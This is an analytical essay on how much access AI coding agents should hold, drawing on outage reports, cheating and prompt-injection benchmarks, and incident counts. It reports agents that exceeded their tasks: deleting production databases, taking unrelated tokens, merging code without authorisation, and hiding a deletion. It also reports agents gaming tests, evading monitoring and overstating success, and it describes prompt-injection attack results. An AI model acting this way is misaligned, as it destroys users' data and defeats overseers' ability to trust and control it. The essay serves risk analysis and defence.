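An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, led to a public argument about whether an agent or its permissions were to blame. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that one AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would have.

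Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

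The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible, because an engineer's role can be too broad and an agent using it can also make a bad decision. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The published accounts also don't establish whether the engineer approved the deletion itself.

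The accounts conflict more sharply over another incident. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon AI tool, had been involved in an earlier disruption. Amazon first told the newspaper that user error was to blame "in both instances" and that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier incident affected only systems outside AWS, but Amazon did not explain this.

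Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same system. But the decision rule depends on how likely a person and an AI agent each are to do so, and how quickly. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. It has better information than the newspaper, which relied on anonymous employees, but it also has more at stake because it sells Kiro to other companies.

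Calling an accident "user error" also shifts blame towards the person using the agent. Amazon's leaders wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, according to the Financial Times, and Gizmodo reported that the company steered staff towards Kiro over rival tools. An engineer who adopts the agent under that pressure may take much of the blame if something goes wrong, even though the company gets much of the benefit. Amazon could also blame user error if a business that buys Kiro has an accident.

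In line with its explanation of the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production and added staff training. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that neither a person nor an AI should have so much access without peer review. If Amazon's explanation is correct, the outage is a strong argument for narrower permissions, whichever model the agent runs on.

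### What restriction costs

Restrictions also have drawbacks and can reduce security. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frustration leads some Codex users to set broad rules, some to switch to Full Access, and others to approve commands they do not understand. Frequent prompts can also make long background sessions impossible. With Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode.

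Customers also describe pressure to skip permission prompts. Before Anthropic released auto mode, Zhou had begun building a substitute at Nuro, where engineers hated the prompts but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

A stricter default can lead to larger losses than a looser one if enough users turn off its checks. Suppose a user who keeps the strict default has an expected loss of $100 a year, and one who turns off every check has an expected loss of $1,000. Under the looser default, which everybody keeps, the expected loss is $250. If 10% of users turn off the strict default's checks, its average loss is $190 and it is still the better choice. If 25% do, the average rises to $325 and the looser default is better. The two are equal when one user in six turns off the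 checks.

It is difficult to estimate how many people would have kept their checks on if there had been fewer prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of sessions started with checks bypassed, so the problem is common, but some of those users might have bypassed any default. The accounts of friction do not show the number either, and they come from vendors that sell the alternative and from customers the vendors chose to feature.

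The argument is also much stronger against prompts than against other restrictions. A prompt interrupts the user each time, but a narrow token or a sandbox interrupts nobody as long as the task stays within its limits. Most actions in the example by Trębacz and colleagues stayed within such limits. A narrow token takes effort mostly at the start, and again whenever the task changes.

Gusto sends its agents' connections to outside tools through a proxy that inspects requests and keeps permissions tightly scoped, and its developers have still removed most repeated permission prompts. Building and maintaining such a proxy is easier for a technology company than for a small business such as a bakery, so small customers depend more on their host to offer access tokens with narrow permissions.

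## Whether a more capable model should be trusted with more access

The case for giving the strongest model the widest access has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A more capable model takes fewer harmful actions per task.
2. It is harder to redirect by prompt injection.
3. Its value depends on broad access.
4. So it should hold the widest access.

OpenClaw's advice to run agents on the best available model relies on the second premise. Anthropic's explanation of why it widened its own agents' access draws on the first and third. Each premise is partly true. Even if all three were fully true, the conclusion would still need a further premise about how much damage the remaining errors can do.

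### Premise 1: fewer harmful actions

Better understanding should prevent some harmful actions. In the bakery, a stronger model might have checked the storage volume's contents before concluding that it was left over from a test. But a model can misread fewer situations and still take more forbidden shortcuts, so its behaviour has to be measured separately from its skill.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often agents running on 20 different models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free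 up space in a shared store of software build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
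| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Newer models from the same developer mostly did better, which supports the premise. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Google's fell from 62.8% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to between 8.0% and 19.5% with the Gemini 4 models. However, Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models, so Google's drop may reflect differences in model size as well as generation.

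Capability explains much less of the difference between developers. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models are all among the strongest available, yet their rates differ by a factor of ten or more. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic hold the seven lowest places. With only 25 scenarios, differences between neighbouring ranks mean little, but chance cannot explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The reported 95% range for Opus 5.5, for example, is about 1.2% to 7.8%. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and also sells private tests to AI developers.

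The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research body, found that staying within set limits did not steadily improve across three OpenAI models. It gave models hacking exercises with such limits and used another model to search the transcripts for violations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often violations occurred in 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the differences among the three OpenAI models may be due to chance. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that cheating shows no clear trend with capability and depends substantially on how the developer trained the model.

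AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its assigned exercise at a higher rate than its predecessors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Customers would probably see fewer such attacks in the finished product, because AISI simulated every action and switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block this activity. But that added safety would come from the classifiers rather than from the model's greater capability, and OpenAI could put the same classifiers around a weaker model.

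A lower rate of harmful actions can also hide a change in their severity. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways. AISI describes one such case, in which it had accidentally set an impossible exercise and the model under test tried to get into AISI's own systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service. The attempt did no damage, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure. A weaker model would probably have given up or made up an answer.

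Test scenarios also differ from daily work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents overstating their success, each in around 2% of them. Some agents merged code into a project's main branch without authorisation. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, overselling and sloppy work occur mostly on larger, harder tasks and on those that software cannot easily check. Most developers give harder tasks to stronger models, so a stronger model could do better than a weaker one on every shared test and still misbehave as often in use.

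The premise is therefore reasonable for particular pairs of models. There is evidence that Opus 5.5 cheats less than Opus 5, for example, but someone switching to a more capable model from a different company can't assume a similar improvement until they look up how both models behave.

### Premise 2: resistance to prompt injection

In the contest that OpenClaw cites, 464 people attacked 13 models by planting instructions in emails, code and web pages (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To test whether more capable models were more resistant, the researchers compared the success rate of attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean resistance rose perfectly in line with capability and 0 would mean no relationship. With so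 few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

A model's capability is only loosely related to how well it resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

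Among Anthropic's models, the larger ones resisted attacks better, and the figures may understate their advantage. The smallest, Haiku 4.5, could reason before answering, while the contest disabled reasoning for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When the researchers reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning enabled and 35% with it disabled, so reasoning may have helped Haiku too.

At least one attack succeeded against even the most resistant model, Opus 4.5, in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against every model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so an attacker with a 0.5% success rate could expect one success in every 200 tries. Attackers in the contest had an unusual advantage because they could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, but they note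 that an agent may read thousands of outside messages and pages a day.

More capable models once tended to be easier to attack. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) found a correlation of +0.64 between users' ratings of the models and the success rate of attacks on them. One plausible explanation is that a model that follows instructions well will also follow an attacker's instructions well until its developer trains it to distinguish them from legitimate ones. If so, a more capable model is resistant only if its developer has done that training.

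Later results fit this account. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering 19 models, attacks succeeded 41.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.4% against Haiku 4.5, although both are small, cheap models. Haiku was less useful under attack, completing 52.6% of tasks compared with 75.0% normally. By December 2026, Google's newest models ranked among the strongest on Gray Swan's injection test, as Faisal reports, but they cheated more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models. Which model is most trustworthy therefore depends on whether the buyer is more worried about attacks or cheating.

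#### The Trajectory Labs test

The figures that most favour trusting more capable models with more access come from a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with Full Access.

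With auto mode's protection removed, in bypassPermissions mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, far less often than attacks on Codex with its reviewer on. Most of the difference between the two products therefore seems to come from the models. This supports the premise for those models, but it is weak evidence about capability in general because the test compared products from two different developers.

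The test had several limitations. Trajectory Labs connected both products to the browser through its own software, so it did not test the safeguards built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that the update could change them. The attackers had also optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and not against any of the models in the results, whereas a determined attacker would tune attacks to the target model.

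It is unclear which company's models that last choice favoured. Attacks built against an older Claude model might work better on its successors than on OpenAI's model, or Anthropic might have trained the successors to resist attacks of this type. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly advises caution when comparing models on a Gray Swan injection test, because Gray Swan trained the test's automated attacker against Claude models.

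*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger soon afterward designed an attack for Claude Code in auto mode, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. This is compatible with the earlier result, which came from a fixed set of attacks rather than one designed for the target. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, also reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider.

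Strong results on prompt injection tests are a good reason to choose a model, but a weaker reason to give it production credentials. The people who most want those credentials are the ones who would tailor an attack to the model.

### Premise 3: value that depends on broad access

"Broad access" can mean access to more kinds of task over time or to more resources during one task. A capable model needs access to more kinds of task to be worth its price, but it often does not need access to more resources during each one.

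The bakery's owner might trust a weak model only to draft replies to customers. A strong one could also change the domain, rebuild the order form and reconcile the month's invoices. Suppose it does ten such jobs over a year, and each needs three permissions that no other job needs. The agent uses 30 permissions in total, but never more than three at once. If it holds all 30 while changing the domain, the other 27 don't help with the job and could let a mistake do more damage.

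Companies already get a lot of work from agents that cannot put their own changes into effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) cites the payments company Stripe, which each week merges more than 1,300 agent-written pull requests that people have reviewed. Anthropic describes an Adobe team that uses agents to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished pull requests.

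The premise is more convincing for open-ended investigations, which people are likely to give to their strongest model. If orders are disappearing, the search may lead from the website to the database and then to the payment provider, and a missing permission at any of them can stall it. But most of an investigation is reading, and read access can't delete an order, although it can expose private data. The agent could request write access once it knows what needs fixing. The owner would lose some hours waiting, which is sometimes expensive.

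The gain to weigh against the expected loss is only the extra value that broad access adds, however impressive the model is.

### From fewer errors to wider access

Suppose a model makes fewer errors than its predecessor, resists attacks better and would be more useful with broad access. It should still get that access only if its remaining errors would be tolerable given the greater damage they could do, and a lower error rate alone cannot establish that.

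The bakery's owner could compare three arrangements, this time with a host that offers a token covering only the domain. A serious error with that token takes the website down for an afternoon and costs $500, while a serious error with a token for the whole account costs $50,000 on average. The stronger model makes serious errors a tenth as often as the weaker one.

| Model | Token | Chance of a serious error per task | Cost of the error | Expected loss per task |
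|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Domain only | 1% | $500 | $5.00 |
| Stronger | Domain only | 0.1% | $500 | $0.50 |
| Stronger | Whole account | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50.00 |

If the owner upgrades the model and widens the token's permissions at the same time, the expected loss rises tenfold, even though the new model is ten times more reliable. Upgrading the model alone cuts the expected loss by 90%. The owner should widen the permissions only if the wider access is worth more than $49.50 per task, which is the difference in expected loss between the last two rows.

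The table holds the cost of an error fixed, but a better model may also make milder errors, which would strengthen the case for wider access. If the stronger model always checked before deleting anything, its errors with access to the whole account might cost $1,000 instead of $50,000, and the expected loss would be $1 per task. Testers could check this by recording the severity of errors as well as their number, but the available evidence does not justify assuming it. AISI expects the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stayed the same, because stronger models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect.

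The stronger model would need an error rate of at most 0.01% for its expected loss with access to the whole account to be no greater than the weaker model's with its narrow token.

### How many clean trials it takes

Showing that a failure is this rare takes far more testing than most people would guess. If a model fails with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, it gets through n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs a run of successes so long that a model failing at rate p would manage it no more than 5% of the time:

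(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, the tester can conclude that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. A run of 10,000 is too short, because a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks on average would have a 37% chance of passing. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

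A bakery that gives its agent 20 tasks a week would need 29 years to finish the test. A company whose agents do comparable tasks as often as Stripe's agents write pull requests would need 23 weeks if its agents made no serious errors, and it might replace the model before then.

Even when no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero. If the 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test had been independent, zero successes would put the rate below about 0.4%. But the test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a model that resists an attack once will often resist it again. If the repeats added no information, the bound would be about 4%. The right bound is somewhere between the two, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test, so it doesn't cover Rehberger's attack, which was of a different kind.

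Testers can use fewer trials when they know which situations are dangerous. Suppose only one task in 100 gives the agent an opportunity to delete the wrong thing. A tester could build 300 such situations and let the agent work through them. If it made no mistakes, its failure rate in those situations would probably be below 1%, or below 1 in 10,000 across all tasks. This takes a hundredth as many trials, but the tester has to know how often the dangerous situations arise and include every important type. In the bakery case, nobody had thought that an error message about storage could be a danger during a domain change.

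Testers also need logs, and checks on the state of the system after each task, to notice failures. Asking the agent is not enough, since AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. A model's stated confidence can replace the trials only if it matches how often the model is right.

A strong record for the previous model, good published results and an understanding of what changed can all justify some confidence in a new model before its first trial. An owner can therefore reasonably start the new model with the access its predecessor had earned for similar work, while watching its first results. The same evidence is much weaker support for granting access that neither model has held.

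### Access granted on evidence of reliability

Operators can grant access for one class of action at a time, once the agent has shown that it performs those actions reliably, instead of granting it by capability. An agent could earn permission to change domain records without gaining permission to delete storage. A weaker model with a long record of reliability could hold a permission that a stronger, newer model lacks.

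In a working draft from September 2026, Hsu and colleagues propose a way for banks to do this. Each deployment of an agent would have a profile listing how much the agent does on its own, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The profile would also include a claim that the agent is reliable within those limits, with supporting evidence. The evidence would have three levels, from lowest to highest: the bank's own records, tests in the bank's environment, and tests carried out by an independent assessor. An agent that failed a minimum safety requirement would get no profile, however good its average performance.

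The claim applies to a specific deployment because the same model poses a different risk with read-only credentials in a test environment than with production credentials. A model update, a new tool or a credential with broader access can void the profile or narrow what it covers. Under this scheme, switching to a more capable model would be a reason to test again, and might temporarily reduce the agent's access.

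Shajari adds that access should sometimes shrink even when the agent has not changed. A trading agent that earned its independence in calm markets has no track record in a severe disruption, so the system would lower its trading limits or require a person's approval until conditions returned to those in which it had been tested. Shajari tested the mechanism only in trading, with a simulated broker.

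A robotics proposal suggests how much supervised operation might be needed before a system is given more independence. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, would grant independence to one robot for one class of task at one site. For work of moderate autonomy near people in an institution such as a care home, the robot would first have to complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. A robot that later fell short would automatically lose a level of autonomy. Eide and Holt say they have not validated these thresholds.

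At 40 hours a week, one person would need ten weeks to supervise 400 hours of trials. A company with 20 classes of task would need 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's work. Even then, by the same arithmetic as before, 400 hours without an intervention would show only that the rate is probably below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the threshold. Showing that it is probably below 0.25 would take 1,200 hours without an intervention. An office agent's trials should take less supervision, because it may finish tasks much faster than a care robot and software can do some of the checking. But its model is also likely to change more often, and each change may mean repeating some trials.

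Customers could share the work of testing by pooling their results, and a vendor with many users is well placed to organise this. Pooled results would reach 30,000 trials quickly, but they would come from other companies' tools, credentials and data, which are the conditions Hsu and colleagues want each profile to specify. Small customers would have to accept results from conditions that differ from their own or keep access narrow.

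An agent would earn permission for common actions first. An agent that edits web pages all day builds up a record within weeks, and its occasional mistakes are easy to correct. The bakery might delete a storage volume twice a year, so its agent would never collect enough trials to justify doing it unsupervised. The owner can keep that permission and spend a few minutes a year deleting the volumes.

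## Confident errors by agents with real permissions

An agent makes a confident error when it acts on a false assumption without signalling doubt, checking or asking. The assumption may concern what an object is, who owns it, what a command will do or what the user meant. The agent would make this kind of error if the bakery's owner asked it to delete an old test volume and it deleted the one with the customers' orders because the two names look alike. In this section, "confident" describes how the agent acts, and "belief" means whatever the action takes for granted. Neither word refers to what the model experiences.

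An agent's doubt helps only if someone can respond to it before the agent acts. An agent working overnight might write at 2 a.m. that it isn't sure which volume is which, then delete one of them a second later. The owner would find the note in the morning, after the order data was already gone.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. In the bakery, each could lead to the same deletion:

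| Reason | What goes wrong | How the bakery loses its orders |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what its action will affect | Asked to delete the test volume, it picks the wrong one |
| Overeager behaviour | The agent serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised | Asked to change the domain, it deletes a volume that seems to be in the way |
| Prompt injection | Somebody else's instructions redirect the agent | A customer's order contains hidden text telling it to delete the volume |
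| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own | It deletes the orders to hide an earlier failure |

A confident error is an honest mistake that the agent makes without checking. One can distinguish it from overeager behaviour, also called overreach, by asking whether the user would have approved the action if the agent's belief had been true. The owner who asked the agent to delete the test volume would have been content if it had picked the right volume, so deleting the wrong one was a confident error.

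An agent can exceed its authority and make a factual error in the same action. In the original bakery example, the agent was changing a domain when it deleted the volume, which it mistook for a leftover from an abandoned test. If it had been right, the deletion would have been harmless, but the owner still hadn't authorised it. The loss happened only because the agent both exceeded its authority and misidentified the volume.

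Better information about the volumes would prevent the error, while clearer limits on the task would address the overreach. Whichever of the four reasons applies, Anthropic's immediate defence is to block the action.

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, so the agent's error was guessing which job to cancel. Anthropic does not report whether the guess was right. An agent that guesses correctly 19 times out of 20 will look reliable, but a wrong guess could delete a colleague's job.

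Another agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other tokens. This was overreach, but it didn't require a false belief, since the agent could have understood what each token was for.

Other entries are harder to classify. Anthropic says an agent deleted some remote code branches out of overeagerness, but also that it had misinterpreted an instruction, which sounds like an honest mistake. Anthropic also describes as overeager an attempt to change the structure of a production database, though an agent might do that because it had confused two databases.

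In August 2026 Anthropic described an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic doesn't say why. The agent may have mistakenly believed that billing access required this role, or it may have overreached, knowing the role was too broad but choosing it because it would certainly work. Either way, the role would have given excess access without immediate visible damage, and whoever held it might have caused harm months later.

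The last category is disputed. In its article on auto mode, Anthropic said it did not currently see misaligned models in practice. Redwood Research, which counts overselling and sloppy work as misalignment, often sees misaligned models.

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted its production database. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

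1. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It met a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. Nobody had asked for a deletion.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
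4. The token's scope was much wider than its purpose and included deleting volumes. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this.
5. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data. The deletion took nine seconds.
6. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old.

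The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

Tom's Hardware reported that Railway eventually restored the data, apparently in full. Railway also extended a 48-hour delay on deletions to the interface the agent had used.

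#### How much rests on Crane and on the agent

Railway confirmed the central facts in Abdelwahab's post on its blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. According to the post, the agent used a token stored on the local machine to delete the database through an old part of Railway's interface. The token covered the whole account. Railway also wanted to make it easier for customers to choose the right scope, which is hard to reconcile with Crane's claim that every Railway token has full power. Customers seem to have had some choice of scope, though perhaps not the option of a token limited to domains.

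Crane is the main source for what the task was, what the token was for and the lack of a warning. When writing the account, Crane was angry with Railway and had already contacted lawyers. As PocketOS's founder, Crane also had a reason to dwell on the vendors' failures more than on the company's own decisions, such as leaving a token in a file and having no recent backup elsewhere. But Crane criticises the vendors' designs in detail, and the points about confirmation and backups hold whoever was most at fault.

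What the agent believed is the least certain part of the incident. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a question about why it had done something terrible. A model can write a plausible explanation from the record of events even if it doesn't match what led to the action.

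The explanation also overstates the agent's violation. The agent said it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which change a project's version history. Deleting a cloud volume violates the spirit of that rule but not its wording. A dangerous action can easily fall outside the written rules meant to restrain an agent.

If the explanation is accurate, the agent made a confident error about which environment the deletion would affect. It had already overreached twice, by deciding on a deletion nobody had requested and by taking a token meant for something else.

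#### The founder's remarks about the model

Crane stresses that PocketOS ran its agent on Anthropic's flagship, "the best model the industry sells", with explicit safety rules in the project's settings. Crane is anticipating vendors who might reply that the customer should have bought a better model.

The case shows that buying a top model is not enough protection, but it is not evidence that top models make such errors more often than others. We can't tell from one accident whether a weaker model would more likely have got stuck before it could delete anything or have deleted something else sooner.

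### Later cases

SecurityLab's *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (2026) ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") describes a purer case of confident error, from July. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare two versions of that structure. Prisma needs a "shadow" database for this, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database.

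Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the outdated files Prisma was rebuilding from did not include them. The agent then stopped, checked for damage and told the developer what it had done. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild and refill the site.

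The developer had authorised work on the database's structure, so the error had little to do with the agent exceeding its instructions. The agent either mistook the live database for a disposable one or did not understand what Prisma does to a shadow database. The command's name, "migrate diff", suggests a harmless comparison. The account comes from the developer's Reddit post, and nobody else appears to have examined the logs.

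In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish season of the television competition *The Challenge*, weeks before its release. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* attributes the report to the newspaper Aftonbladet, whose sources said the agent had access to the production server. A backup system failed, but the raw footage survived, so the producers could edit the season again. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

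As with Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage, TV4's statement could mean that a person gave the agent too much access, or that a person deleted the files. The published reports do not describe what the agent was supposed to do, and there is too little information to tell whether it made a confident error.

| Case | Wrong belief | Access that made it matter | Missing recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
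| PocketOS, April 2026 | The deletion would affect only staging (the agent's own explanation) | A token for the whole account, left in an unrelated file | Backups on the deleted volume, and no delay before deletion |
| Personal website, July 2026 | The live database could serve as a scratch copy | A direct connection to the live database, with power to change its structure | Backups that covered only part of the data |
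| Television edit, October 2026 | Unknown | Power to delete files on the production server | A failed backup |

A better model can make the agent less likely to act on a wrong belief. The developer or company controls most of the other causes, and could have prevented or reduced each loss without knowing what the agent would get wrong. As in the bakery case, a token that covered only domains would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. With a recent backup on another system, recovery would have taken an afternoon.

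An agent can do serious damage even on a trivial task. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a Claude agent deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. Renumbering pages requires permission to change files, which on most computers includes permission to delete them.

### Cyera's count of public incidents

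The security company Cyera tried to count such cases. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including incident databases, the security press and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant ones and sort them into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker.

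The largest group, which they call real-world damage, has 137 incidents:

| Type of damage | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 |
| Disruption of services or physical systems | 30 |
| Silent corruption, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 |
| Financial loss | 19 |

In a reported financial case similar to the cancelled job, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position. It wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT (a token pegged to the dollar), nearly the whole available balance, into another of the user's wallets. The user had authorised a transaction, but not for that amount.

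Two further groups, for poor access control and exposed data, contain 59 and 22 incidents, which brings the total to 218. That matches neither 188 nor 344, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Some incidents may belong to two groups. The collection also defines damage by an agent loosely. It includes stalled robotaxis and a customer-service system that exposed records through a badly configured database, which could happen without an agent taking a wrong action.

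Details of individual cases are not always reliable either. The article says that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had recovered it a month before the article was published. It presents the Kiro outage as caused by AI, without mentioning that Amazon disputes this. Several other cases rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series of posts promoting the launch of Agent Guardian, the company's product for controlling agents. Cyera therefore has a reason to define the problem broadly, but the underlying incidents are still real.

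The 188 cases are good evidence that agents damage production systems without an attacker's help, and that deletion is a common way they do it. The cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agent sessions took place without an incident. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if agents were becoming safer, and press interest could increase the share that people report.

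Deletion is probably also overrepresented in public reports, because a company notices within minutes that its database is gone but may take months to notice that an agent has filled a table with invented records. A company that finds a leaked key may tell nobody.

Anthropic's data come closer to showing how often these errors occur. In May and June 2026, the company used a model to grade coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, the rates for ordinary sessions should be far lower. The figures also combine confident errors with overreach.

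### Calibration and discrimination

Confident errors would do much less damage if agents could identify when they were likely to be wrong and asked for help. To test how well agents judge this likelihood, researchers ask them how likely they are to succeed at a task, or to have succeeded, and compare the answers with the results.

Calibration is how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence on many tasks succeeds on about 80% of them. Discrimination is the agent's ability to assign higher confidence to its successes than to its failures.

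Suppose two agents each do ten tasks for the bakery, and each gets eight right and two wrong:

| | Confidence on the 8 successes | Confidence on the 2 failures | Average confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 99% | 95% | 98.2% | 80% |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help the owner find the two failures, so the owner has to check all ten tasks or accept the risk. Agent B is overconfident by about 18 percentage points, but its discrimination is perfect. Once the owner has learned how Agent B rates its tasks, checking only those rated below 97% will catch both failures.

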